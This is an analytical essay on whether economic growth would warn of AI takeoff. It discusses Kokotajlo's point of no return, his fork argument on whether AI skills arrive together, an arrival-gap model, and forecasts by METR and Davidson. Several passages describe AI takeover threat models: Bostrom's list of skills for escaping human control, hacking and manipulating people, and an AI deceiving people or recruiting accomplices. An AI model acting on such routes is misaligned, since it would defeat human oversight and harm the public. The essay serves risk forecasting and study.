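# AI skills that arrive together, fast takeoff, and whether economic growth would show it

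## AI takeoff, world output and the argument in outline

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from a minor influence on the world to a dominant one. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it will last and how much warning it will give, and many of them have looked for an answer in economic statistics. They most often use gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country. GWP now doubles about every 25 years. If AI is going to transform the world, it seems natural to expect GWP to start growing faster beforehand, early enough for governments and researchers to notice and respond.

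In December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to AI risk, because people could lose control of the situation years before growth picks up, or years after. Kokotajlo did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. Part of the case is a short argument with one branch for a world in which the most important AI skills arrive together and another for a world in which they arrive at different times.

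### Growth as a yardstick

AI takeoff is classically defined as the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a person can do, and superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes those durations but adds that the criteria for a takeoff having happened are generally ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, says in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both hard to pin down, and would rather measure takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world. She now favors measuring the speed of progress in physical technology,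 such as batteries, materials and robots. She still considers world output an important yardstick, though one with complications.

Some definitions of takeoff speed leave out economic growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on AI risk, takeoff speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measures what AI can do more directly, but figures for it are much harder to find than figures for GWP, which statisticians estimate every year and economic historians have roughly estimated back to prehistory.

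Output also lets forecasters avoid arguing about what intelligence is, which is why Cotra used it. Speaking to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined *transformative AI* as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and more precisely as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25, and annual growth would rise from a little under 3 percent to about 32 percent. Cotra and her colleagues wanted to refer to the upheaval itself while staying neutral on whether one unified program or many would cause it, and on objections such as "what if it can't love?" She granted that the definition isn't concrete, since nobody can tell from it what the software would do. For the forecast itself she used a stand-in, the date at which someone could afford the computation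 to train a single model that would bring about the acceleration once people used copies of it everywhere.

In the wording that Kokotajlo quotes, software is transformative if it would cause the tenfold acceleration *assuming* that people use it wherever it would be profitable. By that definition, transformative AI could exist while measured growth stays at 3 percent, because few people use it yet.

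In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to test whether a takeoff is slow. It is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A takeoff counts as fast if output goes more or less straight to doubling within a year. Because the test measures only output, even steady technical progress could count as a fast takeoff, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains.

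Christiano expected a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about his long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the reasoning. Whenever somebody can build something impressive, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been useful. So the world should go through a period of very powerful AI and very fast growth before anything more extreme. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way while there is still time to test weaker systems and persuade governments. In a fast one, transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still holds that it is thirty years away.

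A fast takeoff in this sense would also be very unusual. AI Impacts, with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, searched historical estimates of GWP for any time when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Figures that old are largely guesswork, so the search is mainly evidence that no such doubling has happened in the last five thousand years.

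Kokotajlo collected several arguments he had encountered that link economic growth to the timing of transformative AI. One is that transformative AI is very unlikely because growth has stagnated over the past century. Another is that it must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding at least a little to growth. A third is that anyone who gives even odds to transformative AI by 2032 must give nearly even odds to world growth of 8 percent by 2025. Other forecasters extrapolated long-run growth trends. David Roodman fitted a model to the history of GWP, and according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, it gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth reaches 30 percent or more by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations give about 3 percent or less.

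Economists still look for an AI-driven transformation in economic data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, and the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signals. On July 1, 2026, the lab reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." Output growth was around its historical average and productivity growth showed no break. Only two of the twelve indicators, capital's share of income and the weight of software and research in companies' fixed assets, rated as strong evidence. Findings like these are useful for understanding the economy, but Kokotajlo raised the question of whether they are also evidence about the danger from AI.

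### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in the October 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to reduce the risks from AI should forecast the *point of no return*, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce those risks. They ask when AI will arrive so that they can make plans, and a career plan that pays off in fifteen years is a bad plan if by then nothing can be done. The point of no return may come well before any visible catastrophe, and years before an AI controls anything.

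The essay gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rival developers will soon release their own versions before anyone can persuade them not to. Conquest might still be years away, but it can no longer be prevented. In the second, unremarkable AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI that is good at almost nothing except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously. World output could follow almost any path in these examples, and in the second it might be growing well.

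Kokotajlo cites Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival. Ord makes the same argument about climate change, where the effects come long after the actions that cause them, and says that people should focus on the time when they can still act. Kokotajlo admits that people may lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that this may already have started, in which case "point" is a simplification.

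The point of no return is much harder to measure than GWP. No agency publishes it, and people might argue for decades afterwards about when it happened. Kokotajlo replied that he would rather have an imprecise definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else, and he hoped to find better proxies than growth. That seems right for someone deciding when to act, but a finance ministry planning its tax revenue would have good reason to prefer GWP.

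### One cause, two lags

Kokotajlo reasons about the relative timing of faster growth and the point of no return from what causes each. In his account, growth speeds up because AI systems have acquired certain skills. By speeding up, he means annual growth noticeably above today's, say 9 percent or more. He considered other possible causes, such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing, and thought them unlikely to have this effect within twenty years or so. An AI-induced point of no return is also an effect of AI skills, though perhaps of different ones. Because growth is an effect of AI skills, he compares extrapolating it to predict AI to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

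Each effect also takes time. A company that could automate its warehouses has to buy the robots, rebuild the warehouses and see off competitors who like things as they are. An AI system that could win over a government has to do the winning over. So there are four quantities in play: the date at which growth-producing skills arrive, the lag before they move the statistics, the date at which dangerous skills arrive, and the lag before they bring about the point of no return. Write "gap" for the time by which faster growth precedes the point of no return. Then

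gap = (arrival of dangerous skills − arrival of growth skills) + (danger lag − growth lag)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both kinds of skill arrive on the same day, that businesses need five years to turn theirs into measurable growth, and that the dangerous skills take eighteen months to take effect. The gap is minus three and a half years, meaning that growth speeds up that long after the dangerous skills take effect, and anyone waiting for the growth figures will have waited too long. If the growth skills arrive four years sooner, the gap becomes plus six months. Growth then speeds up first, but only because the difference in arrival dates happens to more than offset the difference in lags. Without such an offset, the two events coincide only if the skills arrive together and the lags match.

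### The fork argument

The two-branch argument takes up one paragraph in brackets, tucked into a list of ways in which the point of no return could come first. It concerns *strategically relevant skills*, meaning abilities that could shift power or control on a large scale, such as AI research, hacking, persuasion or planning. Laid out in steps, the *fork argument* goes like this:

1. The strategically relevant AI skills arrive together or they arrive apart, to some degree.
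2. To the extent that they arrive together, a fast takeoff is likelier, and growth speeds up too late to inform anyone.
3. To the extent that they arrive apart, the skills that speed up the economy may come before or after the skills that bring the point of no return, so growth is a noisy guide.
4. So growth is a poor guide to AI risk either way.

Economic growth is a poor warning sign of AI takeoff in two ways. If the skills arrive together, growth comes too late. Kokotajlo imagines AI going from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply, with growth picking up shortly after the point of no return. He remarks that one might as well count nanobots. If the skills arrive at different times, growth is unreliable. It would give excellent warning if they arrived in certain orders, but nobody could know in advance which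 order to expect.

Kokotajlo called this "a sketch of a fork argument" and headed the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, with "Strong opinion, lightly held." He also allowed that the point of no return might come just as growth picks up, or years later, and took this as support for his view that the two are only loosely connected. In a later review he stood by the post and added that the point of no return will probably come before growth picks up, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. The fork argument supports the weaker claim, that growth and danger are loosely connected, but if the skills arrive at different times, it gives no reason to expect the danger first.

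### Where the burden of proof lies

Before listing any scenarios, Kokotajlo argued that "variance and uncertainty" were on his side. If one set of skills leads to growth after some lag, and another set leads to the point of no return after some other lag, he put the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to arrive together. They would have to show that the skills are closely tied and that the lags are similar.

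This is a good argument against someone who actually expects growth and the point of no return to coincide, and a little arithmetic strengthens it. Suppose the four quantities in the formula vary independently, each with a standard deviation of three years, and the gap averages zero. The gap then has a standard deviation of six years and, if it is normally distributed, the chance that the two fall within a year of each other is about 13 percent. Assuming independence favors Kokotajlo too much, since a general slowdown in AI would delay both sets of skills, and a shared delay doesn't change the gap. But even if the two arrival dates move in perfect step, the chance rises only to about 19 percent. These numbers are made up, but the skills arriving together would still not be enough to make growth and the point of no return coincide, because the lags can differ.

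Hardly anyone needs growth to speed up exactly when the point of no return arrives. Christiano expected growth to speed up first, and a forecaster who watches GWP for warning relies on the same order. On the made-up numbers, with everything independent, growth leads by more than a year about 43 percent of the time. Those are poor odds for a warning sign, and to that extent Kokotajlo is right that people who rely on growth owe an argument. But uncertainty about the timing doesn't support his own stronger claim that the point of no return will probably come first, so he owes an argument for that too.

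One argument for expecting growth first is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some of the useful ways should turn up earlier. Kokotajlo replied that speeding up the whole economy means automating an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and that by then AI may well have automated enough to open at least one route to the point of no return. The 30 percent is only illustrative, and he claimed only that the idea "doesn't seem crazy," so his reply leaves the question open without favoring his view.

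The lags are also in dispute. According to the review attached to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms can deploy a system and get growth from it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind much. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks AI could end the world while self-driving cars are still not on sale to ordinary people, because regulators can delay the cars but not the catastrophe, as Astral Codex Ten reports his view. These are claims about how businesses and governments behave, and evidence can bear on them regardless of who has the burden of proof.

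Kokotajlo also gave a historical example of the point of no return coming before growth took off. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, a position that others would have found very hard to reverse, but world growth only really took off around 1850. Under the copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that growth in some places was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by older standards, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo answered that until about 1700 observers could have put the earlier growth down to noise and recovery from disasters, and by then it was too late. He conceded, however, that the example was weaker evidence than he had thought, and that growth in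 the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth. The example doesn't fully support either side, because growth did rise before 1700 but by little enough to be explained away.

How much a mismatch matters depends on how the growth figures are used. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the computation needed for a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. An error of three years in the date is small next to that uncertainty, so a growth-based definition does little harm to a forecast that covers most of a century. But the same error could make a warning come too late, so the burden that Kokotajlo describes falls mainly on people who use growth as an alarm rather than to mark an era.

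If nobody meets the burden, growth is still a signal, though a noisy one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the point of no return is within two years. They also think there is a 50 percent chance that growth would already have picked up if that were so, and a 2 percent chance if it were not. Seeing growth pick up would raise their estimate from 20 percent to about 86 percent, and seeing it stay flat would lower it to about 11 percent. So faster growth would be alarming, while flat growth, which the Stanford tracker showed in July 2026, is only mildly reassuring. It is even less reassuring to someone who thinks the danger is likely to come before growth picks up.

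## What it means for AI skills to arrive together

The fork argument depends on whether the strategically relevant AI skills are, as Kokotajlo put it, "tightly related." He didn't define the phrase. It could mean that AI systems that are good at one skill tend to be good at the others, that one skill helps to produce the rest, or that they all become useful within a few months of each other. Growth figures can give warning only if enough time passes between events, so his argument depends on the dates. *Bundled skills* are therefore those that become useful at nearly the same time, and the *arrival gap* between two skills is the calendar time from when one becomes useful to when the other does.

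### Which skills matter

Bostrom listed six abilities in *Superintelligence* that would particularly help an AI to take control of the world, and called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives the use of each:

- **Intelligence amplification**: making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing**: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
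- **Social manipulation**: winning support, steering people's decisions and escaping human control.
- **Hacking**: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- **Technology research**: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- **Economic productivity**: making money to spend on the takeover.

Economic productivity is on the list only as a source of funds, and an AI that could get money by hacking might hardly need it.

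Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Kokotajlo's scenarios require much less. An AI could bring about the point of no return just by persuading governments to ignore the fairly small group of people warning about it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a threshold somewhere in between. It argues that terms like AGI and transformative AI leave open which capabilities would matter, so it recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are AI agents better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world.

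Bostrom expected that different AI systems might have very different mixes of skills, but he also thought that one skill could produce others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, might give itself the social skills it lacked. In his takeover scenario, the AI may acquire all its missing superpowers while it improves itself. Intelligence amplification may therefore bring the other five superpowers quickly if it comes first, but it can't speed up their arrival if it comes last.

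It's also unclear how many of the six skills an AI would need. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did it well enough to make trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before allowing that. If that's right, economic skill is dangerous only when combined with another skill, such as the ability to persuade governments to keep the markets open.

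### A model of the arrival gap

A simple model makes "nearly the same time" more exact. Suppose a single number, general capability, rises by *r* points a year. Each skill is useless until capability reaches that skill's starting point, and superhuman once capability has risen another *W* points. The starting points of the different skills lie across a range of *S* points. The transition begins when the earliest skill becomes useful and ends when the latest one becomes superhuman, so

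length of transition = (W + S) / r

Let *L* be the *deployment lag*, the time between somebody demonstrating a skill and enough people using it to affect output. Growth can respond before the transition ends only if (W + S) / r is greater than L. The table uses invented numbers, including a lag of three years and a W of 10 points.

| Case | r | S | Gap between earliest and latest skill | Whole transition | Can growth respond in time? |
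|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills close together | 15 | 5 | 4 months | 1 year | No |
| Skills far apart | 15 | 60 | 4 years | 4.7 years | Yes, with 1.7 years left |
| Skills far apart, faster progress | 60 | 60 | 1 year | 1.2 years | No |

Rearranged, the condition is S > rL − W. The skills must therefore lie more than 35 points apart if r is 15 points a year, and more than 170 points apart if r is 60 points a year.

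The condition favors growth as an early signal, because it assumes that the skills that raise output come first. In the middle row, if economic productivity is the last skill to arrive, it becomes useful after four years and affects the growth figures after seven, more than two years after every skill has become superhuman. Even if economic productivity comes first, a dangerous skill that starts 30 points later will be superhuman after two years and eight months, four months before growth responds.

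Kokotajlo's description of bundled skills includes a stage at which AI can do everything, but badly and expensively. In the model, that stage exists only if the last skill becomes useful before the first becomes superhuman, so S must be smaller than W. The stage lasts from the fourth month to the eighth in the top row. It never happens in the middle row, because the first skill becomes superhuman after eight months and the last is still useless for more than three years after that.

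The result also depends on what "superhuman" means. If a skill counts as superhuman only when it exceeds the whole of civilization, as with Bostrom's superpowers, W might be 100 points instead of 10. Then even the closely spaced skills in the top row would take seven years, and growth would have plenty of time to respond. So someone who argues that growth will come too late can't define the danger by Bostrom's standard and then assume that each skill crosses the whole distance in a few months.

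### Correlation and speed

In this model, one number determines how good an AI system is at everything. Any system that is better at hacking is also better at persuasion, so the two skills correlate perfectly across systems, except where scores are stuck at the top or bottom of a test. But the skills' starting points can be 60 points apart, in which case the skills arrive four years apart.

Schoolchildren show the same pattern. Across a whole school, pupils who are better at arithmetic are mostly better at algebra too, largely because they are older, but each pupil learned addition years before learning to solve an equation. Likewise, when researchers find a single *general factor* behind AI systems' scores on many tests, they learn that the skills rise together, but not how much time passes between one skill becoming useful and the next.

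Speed can mislead in the opposite direction, by making dissimilar skills seem to arrive together. The skills are equally far apart in the bottom two rows of the table, but when progress is four times faster, the gap between their arrivals shrinks from four years to one. AI still becomes superhuman at the first skill while it is useless at the last. But anyone relying on growth figures with a three-year lag would not see the first skill's effect until after the last had arrived.

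METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for several kinds of work from published scores on nine benchmarks. As of March 2025, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were about one-fiftieth as long as those for software, mathematics and science questions, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

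A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, at one doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a factor of 50 takes 3.3 years. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, which shortens that to 1.7 years. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a factor of a thousand, crossing it would take almost six years at the slower rate and three years at the faster one.

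These figures are noisy. Only two benchmarks covered computer use, and in one of them, OSWorld, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures its creators examined. This one weakness may therefore account for much of the gap, although METR pointed out that it might not explain the similarly poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena.

Self-driving is harder to fit into the model. METR estimated that Tesla's system was improving at about 0.6 doublings a year, against roughly three for software. No single r can describe both rates, and software's lead grows about fivefold each year. Faster progress narrows the gap between two skills' arrivals only if the slower skill also speeds up.

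### What a point measures

The model also assumes that each point of capability is the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI works like that. Going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 40, but nobody knows whether going from 20 to 30 percent on a benchmark is the same increase in ability as going from 30 to 40.

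Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines them, but the size of its steps comes from the curve its makers assume connects ability to scores. The index rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons curve upward, and Lewis thinks both graphs show essentially the same thing on different vertical scales. If time horizons were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined.

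Stretching part of the scale changes S, W and r, but not the dates on which skills arrive. That makes it risky to estimate the distance between skills from one index and the speed of progress from another. It also makes faster progress hard to distinguish from greater similarity between skills. If two skills arrive one year apart instead of the expected four, one person can say that progress sped up, and another that the skills were always closer than they looked.

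The order of events is more reliable, because it is the same on any scale that ranks AI systems correctly. People could therefore check afterwards whether the last skill became useful before the first became superhuman, and so whether AI went through Kokotajlo's middle stage. But they can't use the order to forecast when a skill will arrive. A forecast needs a unit that researchers can count independently of the skills themselves, and the most obvious candidate is the computation used in training.

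### Davidson's compute gap

In January 2023, Tom Davidson tried to measure the distance in an Open Philanthropy report that defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate. He asked how much more *effective compute* developers would need to train AI that could perform 100 percent of the tasks than AI that could perform only 20 percent. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, so Davidson called the distance the *effective FLOP gap*. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from about 10 to about 100 million was plausible.

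Astral Codex Ten describes the rough reasoning behind Davidson's estimate of the compute gap between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs and AI that can do all of them. Training a system like GPT-4 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, and an earlier forecast had put human-level AI at around 10³⁵, so the gap had to be less than 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson subtracted three because AI still seemed far from doing 20 percent of jobs. Comparing people suggests a very small gap, since less capable people can perhaps do 20 percent of jobs and their brains differ from those of the most capable by much less than a factor of ten. But AI can already do things that some people can't, so the comparison may not mean much. GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the improvement looked smaller than going from 20 percent of jobs to all of them, so the gap is probably more than two orders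 of magnitude.

Davidson converted distance to time by dividing by speed, as the arrival-gap model does. Effective compute grows through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending, and the growth rates of the three add together. He estimated that human effort alone would raise the effective compute in the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year on average. At that rate, crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

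Simulating human investment more fully, with more bottlenecks, raised the figure to about 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut it to about five. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later examined the software side of that feedback in more depth. Davidson also ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median takeoff was about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

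The estimates of 12 years and five years use the same gap, but AI crosses it faster in the five-year case. In Davidson's simulation, though, the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it were related. When he assumed that human-level AI was easier to build, the gap tended to be smaller and developers also crossed it more quickly, partly because they could still increase the share of the world's chips used for a single training run. If he was right about that, progress would tend to be fastest where the skills were most closely spaced, and economic growth would have even less time to respond.

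The compute gap is a less direct guide to the skills in the fork argument. Because Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value, persuading a legislature or breaking into a data center might get almost no weight. He acknowledged that his framework couldn't predict when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception, although he thought it plausible that this would correlate with things it could predict. He believed that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity. That suggests AI would have the necessary skills by the end of the takeoff, but it might gain them near the beginning.

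His dates are also for what AI *could* readily automate. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made them a priority. The simulation ignores actual delays in deployment. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact and notes that either could be faster. Regulation might spread the impact of very capable AI over decades, or more advanced AI might be adopted more quickly, letting impact catch up. In the arrival-gap model, if L fell from three years to six months, growth could respond in time even to the one-year transition.

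Some of Davidson's forecasts soon looked outdated. He guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's potential around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten called far too conservative within months of the report. The four orders of magnitude are best read as an early attempt to quantify something people had mostly argued about without numbers.

### Jumps, thresholds and two kinds of suddenness

People also confuse bundling with *discontinuity*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above its past trend, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Ratings of chess programs jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five of them across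 all technologies.

At 15 points a year, a jump equal to five years of progress adds 75 points. That would take every skill in the middle row of the table from useless to superhuman in one step, even though the skills lie 60 points apart. So a discontinuity can make very different skills arrive together. But skills can also arrive together without one, as in the top row, where capability rises at a steady rate.

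*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses three older technologies to distinguish sudden jumps from progress that is merely fast. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions, with no sudden leap even when the industrial revolution greatly sped up their development. Powered flight arrived suddenly, largely because so few people were working on it that a small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons were also a sudden leap, but for a physical reason, since a bomb missing one essential part is mostly useless metal.

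A single skill can also seem to appear suddenly because it crosses a threshold. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* imagines an AI that steadily gains one IQ point a day and, in a fairly short time, goes from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them. In the arrival-gap model, this is a skill with a small W. Its arrival may surprise everyone, but it doesn't indicate whether other skills are about to arrive.

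The term "hard takeoff" adds to the confusion. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separates two hypotheses that people often discuss as one. *Sudden emergence* means that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential and then suddenly become extremely capable. *Explosive aftermath* means that AI improves explosively after AGI emerges. A wiki entry, *Sudden emergence*, describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI and the second as a discontinuity from it, and notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

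Skills arriving together and an explosion in capability can each happen without the other. Closely spaced skills might all become superhuman within a year, after which capability keeps rising at 15 points a year as before. The skills would arrive before the growth figures showed a change, but there would be no explosion. Or the skills might arrive gradually over 4.7 years, with economic productivity first, and capability might then start rising at 600 points a year. Growth would have picked up more than a year and a half before the explosion.

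Kokotajlo's argument about skills arriving together is about the period before AI can do everything. But he listed it under AI that "goes FOOM," slang for runaway self-improvement, which people usually associate with the period after that. Evidence that a human-level AI could improve itself very quickly would not show that the skills leading up to it will arrive together.

### Jobs that need every skill

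AI Impacts considers an argument it calls "uneven skills," which complicates any division between skills that arrive together and skills that arrive apart. To replace a person at a job, a machine must be at least adequate at everything the job requires. By the time it is adequate at its weakest skill, it may be far better than any person at some of the others. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for regulators to allow on every road might be superb at noticing bicycles. Cyclists' safety could then improve abruptly when such cars became common, even though the cars' ability to see bicycles had improved gradually for years.

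Suppose a job needs five skills, which become useful one at a time, a year apart, and each improves by 15 points a year. If a machine has to do the whole job alone, it is worth nothing to an employer until the fifth skill arrives in year four. By then its first skill is 50 points past superhuman. The employer sees the machine go from useless to employable at once, as if all five skills had arrived together. With a deployment lag of three years, the job adds nothing to growth until year seven, which is too late even though the skills arrived far apart.

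METR similarly argues that when and how fast AI research or the whole economy is automated will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires. This weakens the fork argument's neat division, since skills that arrive at different times can still affect the economy all at once. But it doesn't make growth a useful warning sign.

AI Impacts was not persuaded that the effect would be large. Machines have often replaced people or older machines, so if uneven skills regularly caused big jumps, big jumps should be common. Not everyone accepts that they are rare. One participant in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* reports looking at 50 technologies and finding big discontinuities in much more than 5 percent of them, although one of the examples, the printing press, is probably wrong, according to a note.

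AI Impacts' other objection is that employers seldom have to replace a person all at once. Drivers already let computers plan their routes, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. In the five-skill job, a person could supply four of the skills in the first year and three in the second, and output might rise from the beginning. This works only for skills that people and machines can divide between them. For example, a person who is still steering can't use a computer's very fast reactions.

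Employers also have a reason to reach the threshold early. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to make such a gun, so the first ones would be very expensive and offer no great leap in value for money. Similarly, companies might pay for an expensive, clumsy version of the machine before all five skills were good enough to make it cheap. Some growth would then come early, though perhaps not much.

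Taking control from people may also require several skills at once, such as strategizing, hacking and social manipulation. An AI that lacked one of them could rely on people to supply it, but it would probably have to deceive them or find willing accomplices, whereas a company can openly hire staff to do what its AI can't. This is some reason to expect AI's economic effects to build up more gradually than its dangerous ones, and so to start earlier. It doesn't apply where the law requires a machine to be competent at a whole job before it may do any of it.

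## Reasons to expect the skills together or apart

The arrival gap between the strategically relevant skills depends partly on what produces them. They might become useful within months of each other if a single discovery or kind of training produces them all, but the gap could last years if each skill needs its own data, tools and practice. People have argued about this since at least 2008, mostly while debating whether AI will improve in a sudden jump. Some of their arguments are good evidence about jumps but weak evidence about the arrival gap.

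### One general ability

The simplest reason to expect the skills together is that general intelligence may be a single thing that developers will at some point learn to build. Rob Bensinger argues this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and abstract mathematics even though evolution never selected them for either. Once AI has this ability and can apply it to science and engineering, he expects it to outperform people by a wide margin immediately or very soon.

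The main evidence that the skills would arrive together is human evolution, which Yudkowsky discussed in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human brain, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can. Chimpanzees share 95 percent of human DNA but understand far less than 95 percent of what people understand. A fairly small change to a primate brain seems to have made mathematics, engineering, law and politics possible, all at once by evolutionary standards. A similar change to an AI system might also give it many skills at once.

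AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for those abilities themselves, and it's unclear that humans are disproportionately better at achieving that success than earlier hominids were. Someone aiming for human-like achievements could probably have made creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. People may also owe much of their success to language and other ways of sharing discoveries, and less to individual brainpower.

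AI Impacts' argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a jump, but a weaker one to someone who expects the skills to arrive together, because a creature that is like a person but somewhat worse is presumably somewhat worse at everything. In the arrival-gap model, AI Impacts has given a reason to think *W* is large, so that each skill takes a long time to go from useful to superhuman, but no reason to think *S*, the distance between skills, is large. Economic growth might still have time to respond, but only because AI would spend years being mediocre at everything.

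Human history is better evidence for skills arriving apart. People with brains much like today's lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and writing is only about five thousand years old. The capacity to learn these skills arrived together, but people developed the skills themselves at different times. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the same distinction for machines. He argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. Even a perfectly general learning algorithm would only make it possible to learn any given skill, and someone would still have to supply the time, information and computation for each one.

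AI might get through this stage much faster than people did. Yudkowsky points out that an ordinary processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week. But fast thinking helps only if the learner already has the information it needs. An AI learning to win over legislators, for example, has to wait for them to respond.

AI Impacts also considers the possibility that human brains are special mainly because they are bigger, in which case adding hardware might improve AI disproportionately. It answers that developers would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement until last. By the time AI was close to human level, they would already be using enormous amounts of hardware and would have made those gains along the way.

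Another version of the argument is that the first general intelligence may start out with impressive amounts of some new trait, because every invention begins with a jump from zero to one. The first airplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide, and inventors did not reach that width by starting with microscopic planes. AI Impacts replies that traits that appear this way are rarely important, because important traits usually have weaker forerunners. A new trait strong enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some broader ability, such as turning resources into profit, that people had long been improving by other means. Such jumps seem to be rare.

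### One algorithm or thousands of parts

Intelligence might also rest on one fairly simple algorithm, and AI Impacts lists several reasons people suspect this. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly. A large class of intellectual work might require little more than the mental moves needed to play Go. And deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, may already be the algorithm, needing only more hardware and some adjustment. Finding such a simple and valuable algorithm could bring enormous progress in one step.

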